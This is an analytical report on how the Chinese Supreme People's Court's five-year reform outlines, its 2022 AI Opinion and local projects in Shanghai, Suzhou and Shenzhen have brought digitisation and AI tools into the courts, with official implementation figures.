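# Smart courts and AI in the five-year reform outlines of China's Supreme People's Court

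## How the Supreme People's Court plans reform, and what it means by a smart court

The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, hears cases of national importance, issues binding interpretations of the law, supervises the courts below it and manages part of their administration. It sits above higher courts in the provinces, which sit above intermediate and primary courts. There are also special courts for fields such as shipping and finance, and more than 3,500 courts in all. Since 1999 the SPC has issued six reform outlines, each setting out about five years of changes to how the courts work. The Fifth Outline, for 2019–2023, made "smart courts" one of ten areas of reform. The Sixth, for 2024–2028, is now in force.

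The SPC defines a smart court as one that does all its business online, discloses its proceedings as the law requires and offers "intelligent" services to judges and the public. Artificial intelligence is only part of this, and much of what Chinese courts count as smart is ordinary digitisation.

### Who decides what goes into an outline

The Supreme People's Court's white paper *Judicial Reform of Chinese Courts (2013-2018)* (2019) says that Chinese courts exercise their power free from interference by "administrative organs, social organizations, and individuals", a list that does not include the Communist Party. Susan Finder (2015), a scholar who has followed the SPC since the early 1990s and writes the blog *Supreme People's Court Monitor*, expected the Fourth Outline to improve justice in most ordinary cases, within a system still led by the Party. The Party also inspects the court.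 One of its inspection groups began about two months of work there in April 2026, and the court's president, Zhang Jun, called accepting the inspection a major political task, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Central Inspection Group Inspects the Supreme People’s Court*.

The best account of how an outline is made concerns the Second Outline and comes from He Fan, an SPC judge who later headed the court's reform office. He Fan wrote in a 2023 book that the courts have not been able to settle reform measures themselves since 2003. Finder retells the sequence in the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Judge He Fan’s (何帆) Book*. In 2003 the Politburo set up a leading group for judicial reform. In July 2004 the SPC sent that group its proposals, on matters such as regional SPC branches and court funding. At the end of the year the Party leadership approved a list of 35 reforms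 that only partly matched the SPC's proposals, and the SPC wrote the Second Outline from that list. He Fan gives no comparable detail for later outlines. Finder guesses that SPC staff have since cleared their drafts with the Party's political-legal committee in advance to avoid another mismatch.

Inside the SPC, a Judicial Reform Office coordinated this work from 2006. It disappeared without announcement in the first half of 2023, and the Research Office took over its duties. In *Update on the Supreme People’s Court’s Judicial Reform Office* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2023), Finder inferred this from changes in officials' job titles. The Research Office was therefore in charge of reform when the Sixth Outline came out.

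### What force an outline has

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, makes laws, while the SPC issues judicial interpretations, which its Adjudication Committee must adopt. According to a summary of the SPC's rules by China Justice Observer, a legal information site, these interpretations have legal effect, and judges who rely on one must cite it in their judgments, after any laws.

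An outline has neither status. It takes the form of an SPC "opinion", which is a policy document. The Fifth Outline's full title begins "Opinions on Deepening the Comprehensive Supporting Reform", according to LexisNexis' *5th Five-year People's Court Reform Outline Introduces 65 Reform Initiatives* (2019). Judges cannot cite opinions as the basis of a judgment, and the SPC has no strict duty to publish them. Most opinions deal with a single subject, while an outline covers the whole court system for five years. An opinion from September 2026, for example, covers only the handling of disputes that involve AI, and the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s AI Policy Document* (2026) gives its background. In the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The “Soft Law” of the Supreme People’s Court* (2020), Finder describes a type of opinion that resembles an outline. Opinions of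 this type put Party reform policy into normative form, provide a frame for further documents and may in time become law.

Courts have to carry out an outline even though judges cannot cite it. China Daily's *Supreme court issues five-year plan on judicial reform* (2019) described courts as having been "ordered" to act on the Fifth. The SPC has a statutory power to supervise lower courts, and provincial courts need its approval for their reform pilots. Local courts then write more specific measures, as the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *How the Supreme People’s Court guides the court system through judicial documents* (2019) describes for SPC policy in general. By the SPC's count, the Fourth Outline's 65 measures had led to 256 further reform documents by the end of 2018, of which the SPC issued 173 alone. Finder suspects that some policy documents matter more to the heads of local courts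 than to ordinary judges. The outlines fit that description well because they give court presidents things to build and organise but contain nothing for a judge to apply to a case.

The first three outlines date from 1999, 2005 and 2009. In a 2022 lecture summarised by the Supreme People's Court Monitor, Jiang Huiling, a law dean who has worked on court reform since the first outline, said that the First raised awareness of what a judiciary is for, the Second changed working methods, and the Third tested ideas in which confidence was still lacking. Jiang called the Fourth (2014–2018) radical, because it changed the status of judges and loosened local control over courts, and the Fifth a supplement to it. Some outlines appeared after the periods they cover had begun. The SPC released the Second, for 2004–2008, in October 2005, and the Fourth in February 2015. The Sixth, which has 45 articles,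 appeared on 26 December 2024, days before the end of its first year (Cao, 2024, *Top court puts juvenile protection on high priority*).

### From public websites to the smart court

Technology entered the outlines by way of openness. In 2013 the SPC told all courts to disclose more of their work through three national websites, the transparency platforms, and in the Fourth Outline it wanted all three running by the end of 2015. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart courts, smart justice*, a Leiden doctoral thesis, describes them:

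- China Court Trial Online broadcasts hearings, and had carried more than 20 million by late 2022.
- China Judicial Process Information Online lets the parties follow their case, contact the judge and receive documents.
- China Judgments Online publishes decisions. It held over 137 million in November 2022, although the SPC had begun to scale back publication in 2021.

The judgments site matters most for AI because software that suggests earlier cases, or warns a judge that a draft departs from the usual result, needs a large store of decisions for comparison. The site also lets the SPC monitor lower courts. Papagianneas, drawing on work by Ahl and Sprick, suspects that this internal oversight matters more than openness to the public.

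The SPC introduced the term "smart court" in its 2016 work report to the legislature. Zhou Qiang, then the court's president, called for an information system by the end of 2017 that would record every step in trial and enforcement. The SPC gave a full definition in its 2017 Opinion on Accelerating Smart Court Construction. In Papagianneas's translation, smart courts use advanced information systems to support "online handling of all business", disclosure of the full process in accordance with law, and "all-round intelligent services". Under the Opinion, the technology should serve the public, adjudication and enforcement, and court management.

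Only the clause on intelligent services calls for anything like AI. A court could largely meet the other two with scanners, a network and a website. The definition also sets no threshold for when a court counts as smart. Local practice broadened the term further. Papagianneas describes a pattern in which the central authorities set principles and local courts try out the details, so smart courts differ considerably between cities.

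### Digitisation and AI functions

The Supreme People's Court promoted five standard modules for online litigation: filing a claim, paying the fee, exchanging evidence, attending a hearing by video and receiving the judgment electronically. None of them requires AI. Each moves an existing step from paper or the courtroom to a screen, and a person still does the legal work.

AI functions do some of that legal work, or at least prepare it. The *Development Report on China's Court Informatization No.1 (2017)* groups three of them under "intelligent trial": supplying judges with relevant legal material, warning of deviation in a judgment, and generating documents. It puts convenience services under a separate heading.

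Faxin, a legal database that the SPC launched in 2016, has a later version that courts can build into their case-handling software to search for similar cases. The program reads the electronic case file and labels the legal relationship, the facts and the points in dispute. From these labels it assembles what Papagianneas calls a "portrait" of the case. It then retrieves earlier cases and sorts them by official standing, with the SPC's guiding cases at the top. It also adds the legal provisions that seem to apply, with their revision history. The judge checks and corrects the labels.

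Shanghai's High Court began developing the 206 System in 2017 with the voice-recognition company iFlytek. The system deals more with the substance of a case. It helps police, prosecutors and judges check evidence in criminal cases against common standards, and it can generate the judgment in cases under summary procedure. A human still makes the final decision.

All of this depends on digitisation. Faxin cannot process paper files, so in 2016 the SPC told courts to create electronic files as each case proceeded. At first this meant more work for court staff, who had to scan the paper.

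### The caseload problem

The official argument for the technology starts from the problem that courts have too many cases and too few judges. According to Jia Yu's *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts", 2024), Chinese courts accepted just over 13 million cases in 2012 and over 33 million in 2022, while the number of judges hardly rose. Primary court judges closed an average of 274 cases each in 2022. The average exceeded 300 in nine provinces and 400 in the busiest province.

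Jia, president of the Shanghai High People's Court, gives no count of judges. The Supreme People's Court reported in 2019 that reform had raised the number of front-line judicial personnel by over 20 per cent, though that may reflect people moving into casework from other posts. The SPC's March 2024 work report, which the Supreme People's Court Monitor analysed, gives a higher caseload than Jia does, with 45.6 million cases accepted in 2023 and 357 cases per judge, up from 187 in 2017. It puts growth over the previous year at 15.6 per cent, which implies about 39 million cases in 2022. That is well above Jia's figure, so the two series probably count different things, but both show a very heavy caseload.

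Jia concedes that some earlier systems designed to save judges' time added to their work, because judges had to type in the data, and that some expensive systems went almost unused.

### The digital court

Jia's answer is the "digital court", which the article defines as a change in the role of technology from an auxiliary tool to a working method used in everything a court does. The court builds "scenario models", each aimed at one recurring problem, and runs them on its accumulated data to find errors and risks that no single judge would see. One model compares the list of debtors under spending restrictions with the list of those who have since paid, and finds anyone whose restrictions the court forgot to lift.

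Jia sorts the uses into five fields:

- **Case handling.** Models look for related cases and sham lawsuits, such as divorces staged to put property out of creditors' reach.
- **Supervision.** Models watch for missed deadlines, wrong citations and odd patterns, including representatives whose clients receive suspended sentences unusually often.
- **Services to the public.** The system can remind a party that a freeze on the other side's assets is about to lapse.
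- **Social governance.** The court passes on what its cases reveal, for instance by sending the tax authorities a list of home sales with suspiciously low declared prices.
- **Internal administration.** This covers personnel, documents and equipment.

A model begins with a judge who has noticed a problem and can state a rule for finding it. The project team turns the rule into a model and tests it on the court's own past cases, then on cases from the whole city. If enough of the cases it flags prove correct, the team adds the model to the case-handling system, where it alerts judges or their superiors. By June 2024, Jia reports, Shanghai's courts had proposed more than 6,000 scenarios and built 1,390 models, of which just over 320 had been added to the system.

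Less of this is AI than the vocabulary suggests. The debtor check compares two lists, and Jia says that a model's algorithm is the judge's screening rule translated into technical language. Language-processing AI is used earlier, to break documents into data that the rules can be applied to. Shanghai extracted about 1.34 billion data points this way from 4.83 million judgments and other case papers.

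Jia presents the digital court as the third stage of court modernization, after computers and networks from the 1990s and the smart court from 2017. In this account, the smart court moved work online and stored the resulting data, and the digital court puts that data to use. Judges now lead development instead of handing a specification to a contractor, and a model built in one court is available to all the others in the city. Jia, who heads the court that promotes the newer term, somewhat overstates the contrast. The SPC had already asked for big data, "dynamic oversight" and early warnings in its 2017 Opinion. Shanghai mainly added a method for producing such warnings in large numbers, with judges writing the rules.

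The article closes with three principles for any digital court: judges keep the power to decide, courts protect judicial data, and models stay reliable, which for Jia means that people can explain, test and verify them. Jia bases the first principle on the SPC's 2022 policy document on AI, which bars AI from ever replacing a judge's decision. Yet the same article describes judges working under the constant "gaze" of the platform, with a duty to check and answer its alerts. A judge who disregards an alert, seriously breaks the rules and gets a case badly wrong may face a disciplinary inquiry as well as a correction of the case. So although judges still make the decision, they take a risk by overriding the software that they would avoid by following it.

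## What the two outlines commit the courts to

Where the national outlines cover technology, the SPC mostly asks courts to explore, study or improve something, without setting deadlines or numerical targets. The outlines are much vaguer than the rules used by Shanghai's digital court, which are precise enough for a computer to apply. The SPC's most detailed commitments on AI are in a separate policy document issued in December 2022, between the two outlines.

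### The Fifth Outline (2019–2023)

According to LexisNexis, the Fifth Outline has three parts: general requirements, the 65 measures, and a final part on organisation, which covers matters such as leadership, scheduling and guiding public opinion. Smart courts and stronger Party leadership in the courts each have a separate area in the outline, according to China Daily.

Two official summaries, one in China Daily and one in the Supreme People's Court's *SPC releases guideline on five-year plan of judicial reform* (2019), describe four tasks that involve technology. Neither gives the numbers of the measures.

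- Courts at all levels should make better use of big data and AI to serve litigants.
- Courts should explore how to deliver legal documents online.
- Courts should study how to build a litigation system that works through mobile phones.
- The SPC itself would try to use advanced technology to deliver documents abroad, which had proved difficult.

None of the four has a deadline or a target in these summaries. The wording also requires little, since a court can "explore" online delivery without delivering any documents that way. The SPC set measurable goals in its Development Plan for court informatisation. It revised that plan to fit the Fifth Outline, according to *中国法院信息化发展报告(No.4·2020)(英文版)* (2020), the English edition of an annual report on court technology.

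Hu Shihao, then head of the SPC's Judicial Reform Office, told reporters that the plan aimed to make things more convenient for litigants and that technology would also help judges cope with the growing number of cases. Measure 26 deals more directly with judging and, unlike the other tasks, has a compulsory element.

### Measure 26 and the duty to search

Measure 26 deals with courts sometimes applying the same law differently, a problem that predates court software. In the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *China's new judicial reforms on case law & other guidance* (2019), Finder traces this partly to how China drafts its statutes, which often leave important questions open, so the SPC has to supply the detail.

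The measure covers several tools for making decisions more uniform. The SPC is to improve its procedures for drafting, reviewing and cancelling judicial interpretations, as well as the system of guiding cases, which judges rarely cite. Provincial high courts are to file their own guidance and reference cases with the SPC. Finder calls this delicate because the Legislation Law forbids courts other than the SPC from issuing specific interpretations of the law, yet high courts have long published guidance that works much like such interpretations.

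The measure's final sentence calls for better arrangements for "mandatory searches and reporting of analogous cases and new types of case". Finder took this to mean that judges would have to look for similar earlier cases and, in some circumstances, report what they found. A judge might have to do so before taking a difficult case to a specialised judges' conference, which gives the panel hearing the case non-binding advice. An SPC document had already required searches in 2018, before the Fifth Outline. But when Finder wrote in 2019, the SPC had not yet issued detailed rules, and it was unclear what judges had to search. Finder expected this to differ between fields of law.

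Measure 26 does not mention AI, and a judge could comply with an ordinary keyword search. But judges who have to search more than 100 million judgments will want software that does it well, so the measure gave courts a reason to buy or build similar-case tools. It sets no deadline and does not specify how many cases the duty should cover.

The measure also strengthens the SPC's control over other courts. Finder describes the search as a way to make decisions more consistent with each other and with the SPC's views. Within the SPC, a ruling that departed from the court's own earlier rulings already needed special approval. Finding a precedent may save a judge time, but because the judge must report it, others can more easily see when a ruling departs from it.

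### The 2022 AI Opinion

In December 2022 the SPC issued its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Judicial Application of Artificial Intelligence*, a 20-point policy document. It still used the language of the Fifth Outline, listing "comprehensively deepening" the smart court among its aims.

Under Point 2, the courts were to have a fairly complete system of AI applications by 2025. This system would "markedly" reduce judges' routine work, help to keep the courts free of corruption and improve their management. By 2030 it should offer high-level assistance at every stage of a case and reduce routine work "greatly". The SPC also wants the public to have broadly accepted its principles for using AI by then.

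These goals have dates but no figures. The SPC gave no baseline for routine work and did not define what counts as a fairly complete system. The first date has passed, and two people could look at the same courts and disagree about whether they met the goal.

The Opinion is more specific about what AI should do. Points 8 to 11 list 21 functions in four groups:

- To help with cases, AI may guide the review of evidence, suggest laws and similar cases, support the judgment itself in all types of case, and draft and check legal documents.
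- To reduce routine work, it may sort and archive electronic files, fill in case data, separate simple cases from complex ones, suggest where and how to deliver documents, take transcripts and help to trace assets.
- For court management, it may warn when a judgment departs from the usual result, recheck enforcement cases that a court has closed, look for irregular conduct and flag corruption risks.
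- For the public and for local government, it may recommend legal services, answer questions, help people to estimate how a lawsuit might end and warn of social risks.

Under Point 12, courts are to keep looking for further uses for AI. Much of the listed work is clerical, and mistakes in it are usually easy to spot and correct. Using AI to support the judgment itself is riskier, because a judge under pressure may accept a plausible draft without working through the case.

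The SPC set five principles for all these uses. The first requires AI products to be lawful and secure and to protect state secrets, personal data and privacy. The second requires them not to discriminate, so that flaws in the data or the model do not affect the fairness of a trial. The third limits AI to assisting judges, the fourth requires transparency, and the fifth requires respect for public order, morality and the "socialist core values" that the Party promotes.

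The limit on AI's role is the firmest of the five. Point 5 forbids AI from replacing a judge's decision "no matter what level technology reaches", and its output may serve only as a reference. Judicial personnel must make every decision, the responsible judge or panel must exercise the power to decide, and whoever decides bears final responsibility. A judge therefore cannot excuse a bad judgment by blaming the software, though the rule cannot ensure that the judge has thought about the case independently.

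Users also have the right to refuse AI assistance and to stop using a product at any time. This protects a judge who does not want a machine-written draft, but it gives much less protection against monitoring, because the same point of the Opinion allows superiors to use AI output as a reference when they supervise trials. The user of a deviation warning may be the judge's superior, and nothing in the Opinion lets the judge opt out of the superior's checks. This can matter a great deal, as in Shanghai, where judges have a duty to answer alerts.

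The transparency principle has a similar gap. Courts must be able to explain, test and verify how a system collects data, interprets legal language and reaches its suggestions, and they must describe its functions and limits in plain terms when they introduce it. "Relevant responsible" bodies, which the SPC does not name, are to review and register these systems. But the Opinion does not require a court to tell the parties that a judge used AI in their case, and it gives them no procedure for challenging the system's output.

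Point 20 adds ethics reviews, compliance checks and security assessments. It also mentions a judicial AI ethics committee but does not specify who its members would be or whether it could stop a project.

### The Sixth Outline (2024–2028)

The Sixth Outline is best dated to 26 December 2024, the date given by Cao and Xinhua's *China highlights judicial protection of property rights* (2024). Global Times' *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024* (2024) also reports an SPC press conference that day. China IP Law Update's *China Releases the Sixth Five-Year Reform Outline of the People’s Courts (2024-2028)*, a post on an American lawyer's blog, gives 25 December, which may reflect the time difference.

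By then the SPC had apparently replaced "smart court" with "digital court" as its main label. Zhu and Finder (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*, point out that the Sixth Outline uses the term "digital courts", and that the SPC's 2026 report to the legislature gave digital courts their own section for the first time. The new term fits the approach Shanghai had been promoting, but it does not show that other courts have adopted Shanghai's methods.

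Technology was also less prominent when the SPC presented the document. In 2019 the court's own English announcement opened with big data and AI. In 2024 Xinhua began with property rights, while Cao began with the protection of children and the business environment. These openings suggest that the SPC was no longer promoting its reforms mainly as technological modernisation, although news summaries are a poor guide to how much of a 45-article text concerns technology.

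AI appears in article 9, which concerns what the translation calls "new productivity", the official term for growth driven by advanced technology. There the SPC undertakes to improve the rules for deciding cases about AI, algorithms, online infringement and unfair competition involving data. It also promises clearer rules on who owns data, how people may trade it and who shares in the proceeds. Article 8, on the business environment, covers subjects such as monopolies and bankruptcy and does not mention technology. Zhu and Finder add that the SPC plans to amend the rules of the internet courts, which specialise in online disputes, to support the digital economy. All of this concerns the cases that come before courts, not the software that judges use.

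Finder's full analysis of the outline, *Decoding China's Sixth Five-Year Judicial Reform Plan*, came out in the *German Journal of Chinese Law* in January 2026. In the later commentary with Zhu, Finder reads the outline as a signal of the new and established priorities of the Party leadership and the SPC. Because the SPC addressed the outline to lower courts, it contains more about forthcoming technology rules than the annual report to the legislature does.

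In February 2025 the Party's central leadership issued its Opinions on Strengthening Adjudication Work in the New Era. Zhu and Finder consider the Opinions more authoritative than the outline, though the outline gives lower courts more detail. In a procurement document, the Shanghai courts justify buying software to help judges with their cases by citing the Opinions as an explicit call for stronger digital courts. Shanghai had begun building its digital court in 2023, so within about two years the term "digital court" had entered both an SPC outline and Party policy.

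According to *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu and Finder, 2026), the SPC's plan for 2026 still includes "deepening digital courts" among the ways to carry out the Sixth Outline, along with tasks such as improving case management and strengthening grassroots courts.

The table below compares the two outlines with the 2022 AI Opinion. The entries for the Fifth Outline are based on the official summaries and measure 26, and those for the Sixth on articles 8 and 9 and on Zhu and Finder's commentary.

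| | Fifth Outline | 2022 AI Opinion | Sixth Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term used | Smart court | Smart court | Digital court |
| Place of technology | One of ten reform areas; case searches in measure 26 | The whole document | Digital courts among the reform tasks; AI and data disputes in article 9 |
| AI functions named | General use of AI to serve litigants | 21 functions in four groups | None in articles 8 and 9 |
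| Safeguards | None in the summaries or measure 26 | Judge decides and bears responsibility; users may refuse AI; reviews of systems | None in articles 8 and 9 |
| Measurable targets | None in the summaries or measure 26 | Goals for 2025 and 2030, without figures | None in articles 8 and 9 |

### New rules for judges who use AI

The SPC is now drafting a further policy document on AI-assisted adjudication. It held two meetings on the draft in November 2026, with legislators, scholars, lawyers and officials from Party and government bodies. According to the SPC's account of the meetings, it has developed its own large AI model, trained on laws, judicial interpretations and many cases, and some intermediate and basic courts are testing it. The SPC wants the new rules to fill gaps in the existing ones as testing continues.

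Those present agreed that judges must lead and technology must assist, which repeats the position of 2022. They also agreed that the courts should put the quality of judgments first and never pursue efficiency for its own sake. This is a change of emphasis, since a main goal in 2022 was to reduce judges' workload. The tools are to run inside the courts' "one network", a national system for handling cases and office work, which should make the tools easier to control. Zhu and Finder say this system allows supervision of each case from beginning to end, so it may also increase control over judges.

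Several suggestions went beyond the 2022 Opinion. Officials proposed ethical tests before a system goes into use, monitoring while it runs and an evaluation afterwards. One wanted separate treatment for generative AI and for AI that analyses large sets of data. Another asked the SPC to put its "red lines" and list of prohibited uses in a separate chapter, which suggests that the draft already contains some prohibitions. Clear bans on particular uses would be easier to enforce than the general rule that AI may not replace the judge. Other participants, by contrast, asked for wording that leaves room for future technology.

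One participant asked the SPC to consult more judges who hear cases every day. Another warned that AI raises new questions about how courts train their younger staff. If software does the research and writes the first draft, junior judges may get less practice at the work they will later have to check.

### Rules for disputes about AI and data

Article 9 of the Sixth Outline covers how courts should decide lawsuits over AI. This is a separate line of policy from the courts' own use of technology.

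The SPC set up a drafting group in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, and announced in April 2026 that a guideline on AI disputes was coming, *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026) reports. On 27 May, Liu Guixiang, a senior member of the SPC's adjudication committee, announced a broader programme to refine the courts' rules on data rights, data transactions and AI-generated content over 2026–2030, according to Xinhua's *China to Refine AI-related Legal Framework* (2026). That period matches the national five-year plan and ends two years after the Sixth Outline.

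The 24-article guideline followed on 7 September 2026. Under the SPC's published text, a person who causes harm with AI is normally liable only if at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Courts judging fault should consider how autonomous the system was, what risks it carried and what its developer or provider did to prevent harm. Copying someone's recognisable face or voice without consent generally infringes that person's rights. Developers may usually train models on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused. A generative AI provider becomes liable for content that violates a person's reputation or privacy if it fails to act in time after that person notifies it.

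Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that businesses may be liable when their algorithms charge consumers different prices for the same goods without good reason. In an earlier case that Zhu and Finder describe, a court found no liability for a false answer from a generative AI system, because the developer had taken due care and the error had caused no harm.

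Like the outlines, the guideline is a policy document. The Monitor explains that the SPC drafts judicial interpretations slowly because it intends them to last, so an opinion was better suited to a fast-changing subject.

The guideline covers only part of what Liu had announced in May. The drafters could not agree on whether copyright protects AI-generated content, or on when developers may use copyrighted works as training data, and they left both questions out. Disputes over data are still rare. Courts concluded more than 36 million cases in 2025, and 908 of them were about data ownership and transactions, a quarter more than the year before.

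## What official sources report about implementation

Nearly all the figures on how far the courts have carried out these plans come from the courts or from researchers who use the courts' data. They appear in the SPC's annual work reports, its white papers on reform, two evaluations of smart courts, and a yearly report by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body. Many of these figures have little to do with AI.

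### Who reports, and what they count

The SPC's president delivers a work report to the legislature every March. According to Zhu and Finder, senior Party leaders review the draft, and the SPC incorporated comments from Xi Jinping into the 2026 version. The report mainly covers the number and types of cases the courts accepted and concluded, with a few sentences on technology.

Even the case totals are hard to compare between years. Courts used to mediate many disputes before registering them as cases, but since 2025 they have registered them first. In an annex to its March 2026 work report, the SPC explains that it subtracted disputes settled by early mediation from both years' totals before comparing them. On this basis, courts accepted 37.5 million cases in 2025, 10.8 per cent more than in 2024. But CGTN's *Graphics* (2025), a summary of the previous work report, gives a 2024 total of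 more than 45 million. Comparing the two published totals would therefore show a fall of about a sixth instead of the rise the SPC reports.

Each white paper covers several years of reform. The one on 2013–2018 gives a count of further documents, which shows how many rules exist but not whether courts follow them.

The two evaluations assess courts at every level, one internally and the other through a third party. *中国法院信息化发展报告(No.4·2020)(英文版)*, the 2020 edition of the CASS report, lists six areas they cover: planning, leadership, networks, transparency, "intelligence" and general support. Only one of the six concerns intelligent functions, so a court could presumably do well with very little AI. The SPC used the results to find gaps, such as databases that could not exchange data, and to plan budgets.

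CASS combines national totals with examples from individual courts, most of them success stories. An outside evaluator can inspect a court's website, but the records that would show how many files a court has scanned, or how often judges open a program, are on the courts' private network. CASS and the third-party evaluators probably have to rely on the courts for these figures.

### The Development Plan for 2019–2023

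The SPC updates its Development Plan every year and moves the five-year period forward, which makes it hard to hold the court to the targets in any one version. The SPC adopted a version for 2021–2025 but did not publish it, so Papagianneas had to use the plan for 2019–2023.

In that plan the SPC reported that 95 per cent of courts had digitised service halls, 83 per cent had online service networks and 78 per cent had telephone hotlines. The halls contain machines that turn a litigant's paper documents into digital files on the spot. The SPC also reported that 96 per cent of courts had systems for managing staff, and that every court recorded and monitored its case information in full. Some courts had linked their staff and case systems so managers could follow each judge's work in real time and assess it.

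These percentages describe the courts at the start of the plan, so they do not measure the Fifth Outline's results. They also count every court that has a system, regardless of how often its staff use it. In the same plan, the SPC criticised what Papagianneas translates as "emphasising construction and light application", meaning that courts built tools and then left them largely unused.

The SPC identified many "deep-seated problems". It said that what courts built did not match the plans, technical standards were poor, and many applications lacked a clear legal basis. Most online services covered only filing a case and receiving notices, so lawsuits that began online soon went back to paper. Courts were short of computing power and storage, departments exchanged little information, and some regions were far behind others.

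To fix this, the SPC called for stronger central planning, a new evaluation index, more data sharing and tighter security. Papagianneas points out that the last two conflict, because a local court that does not want to share its data can now cite security as the reason.

The 2020 CASS report gives some idea of the first year's progress. It reports that by December 2019, 93 per cent of courts had a system for creating electronic files as a case proceeded, but only 72 per cent of case files were electronic. The second figure is more useful because it measures files rather than installed systems.

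CASS also reported on two of the Fifth Outline's vaguer tasks. Courts under 26 provincial high courts had started to use a national platform to deliver documents online. "Mobile micro courts", which let people conduct lawsuits through the messaging app WeChat, were available in more than ten provinces, and Zhejiang's courts had used them to handle over 740,000 cases in about a year. The courts did more than "explore" these services, although neither needs AI.

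Some of the CASS figures concern AI. Courts in Hebei province used software to generate more than 24 million documents, and CASS reported that this cut judges' routine work by over 30 per cent. Only 1.95 million of the documents, about 8 per cent, were judgments. Speech recognition, which produces a transcript for the clerk to correct, reportedly shortened hearings by 20 to 30 per cent on average, though hearings may be a small part of the time a case takes.

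### From measure 26 to Faxin

The duty to search for similar cases is one of the few outline commitments that can be traced to a working program. In 2019 the SPC called for mandatory searches in Measure 26 of its Fifth Outline. In 2020 it issued two opinions, one on similar-case searches and one on applying the law consistently. According to Papagianneas, developers responded by producing version 2.0 of Faxin, the SPC's legal database.

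The database itself is older than the commitment, since the SPC began work on it in 2012. The main change in the new version was that judges no longer had to go to a separate database and type in a search. In a suit over an unpaid loan, for example, it would work in five steps:

1. Faxin labels the electronic file. The labels might be "private lending", the sum and date of the transfer, and a dispute about interest.
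2. It combines the labels into the "portrait" of the case, and the judge corrects them where necessary. A mistake here matters, because the program uses the labels to find everything else.
3. It looks for earlier cases that match. After the SPC's guiding cases come its "typical cases", then reference cases from the provincial high courts. It ranks ordinary judgments by the level of the court, with the SPC at the top.
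4. It suggests the particular provisions that seem to apply, and not just the name of a law.
5. When the judge cites a provision in a draft, it adds background: whether the provision fits the case, what it is for, and which higher, lower and related rules bear on it.

Steps 3 to 5 favour consistency, since two judges with similar files should see the same material in the same order. This depends on how accurately the software matches cases. In 2019, before version 2.0, CASS put the accuracy of similar-case software at 70 per cent in general and above 95 per cent for the ten most common types of civil and criminal case. CASS did not explain how accuracy was measured. The pattern is plausible, though, and implies that the software was weakest on unusual cases, where judges are most likely to need help.

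In early 2024, the SPC added a much smaller collection of approved cases, the People's Court Case Database. It held 5,216 edited "reference cases" in December 2025. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, these rank above all other cases except guiding cases. The SPC reviews every entry and says the database covers all common crimes and types of claim. A judge who starts there is choosing from cases the SPC has picked as examples, instead of from all published judgments.

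Judges can also put legal questions to an internal service, the Court Answers Platform. By the March 2026 work report, it had given more than 890,000 answers, most of them not public. According to the SPC's account of its November 2026 meetings on its draft AI rules, one participant said that both resources are now part of the AI application being tested in some courts.

The SPC reports that the database had received more than 43 million views by early 2026. It says both resources have made judgments more consistent, but a count of views cannot establish that. A better test would be how often judges change a draft after seeing an earlier case, or whether similar cases now have more similar outcomes than they did in 2019.

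### What the SPC claimed at the end of the Fifth Outline

In March 2023 the SPC told the legislature that people could now use all court services online and that all proceedings were open to the public in accordance with the law. These claims closely match the first two parts of the SPC's 2017 definition of a smart court. Xinhua's *'Intelligent courts' highlight of Chinese judiciary* (2023) reported that since early 2020, litigants had filed nearly 30 million cases through a national online platform and courts had held 5.04 million hearings by video.

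There was about one video hearing for every six online filings, so most people who filed a case online apparently did not argue it online. Some of the growth reflects necessity rather than a preference for the technology, because the pandemic closed courtrooms for part of this period.

SPC researchers, cited by Papagianneas, reported in 2022 that courts had used electronic or online litigation in 18 per cent of trials by the end of 2021, up 17 percentage points from 2016. They also announced that smart courts could now do all their business online. Both statements can be true, since courts may be able to work online without doing so in most trials. The low share is not necessarily a failure, because the SPC's 2021 rules require the parties' consent to online proceedings.

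### Suzhou's judicial assistant

Since 2024, official claims have shifted from online services to programs that read files and draft documents. In one of the best-known examples, judges in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, use a "judicial assistant" to review case files, ask questions, generate documents and monitor hearings. China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025), citing a CASS report, reports that about 655 judges used the assistant for 132,000 cases, and that in most of them it cut the time spent reviewing files and drafting documents by about half.

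The article gives the dates as "Jan 1, 2024, to Jan 31", without a second year. The period probably ended in January 2025, because a workload of about 200 cases per judge is plausible over 13 months but hardly possible in one.

Halving the time for reading and drafting would shorten a case by less than half, because the judge still has to hold hearings, deal with the parties and check the draft, and the parties still have to wait for deadlines and a free courtroom. If reading and drafting took up 40 per cent of a judge's day, for example, the assistant would free a fifth of it. China Daily gives no comparison with judges who worked without the assistant and does not report who measured the time.

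### Shenzhen

The largest claims come from Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong. Its courts began developing an AI system in 2023, introduced it for civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024, and later extended it to administrative and criminal cases. Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) describes how the system works, based on an interview with Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project from early on.

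The courts and a Chinese AI company used statutes, judgments, legal scholarship and answers from the Court Answers Platform to adapt a general language model to legal work. Eleven judges worked on the project full-time. The system uses the complaint, the defence and the evidence to summarise the facts and identify what the parties disagree about. It then suggests questions for the hearing. After the judge reaches a preliminary decision, the system drafts the reasoning, which the judge revises. It looks up the law in a database as it writes to reduce invented citations.

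This goes well beyond Faxin, which finds material but leaves the writing to the judge. The order of the steps complies with the SPC's rule that AI may not replace a judge's decision, but only if the judge actually decides first.

In September 2026 the Shenzhen courts published a white paper on the system. According to the white paper's main figures, reported in Southern Metropolis Daily's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026), by the end of August the system had helped review 609,000 case files and draft 678,000 documents, and had given what the courts call "deep" assistance in more than 700,000 cases. In some situations it reduced a day's work on a file to less than an hour.

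In 2025, Shenzhen's judges concluded 744 cases each, 249 more than in 2024. The rate of appeals fell by 48 per cent, and the rate at which higher courts changed judgments or sent cases back fell by 65 per cent.

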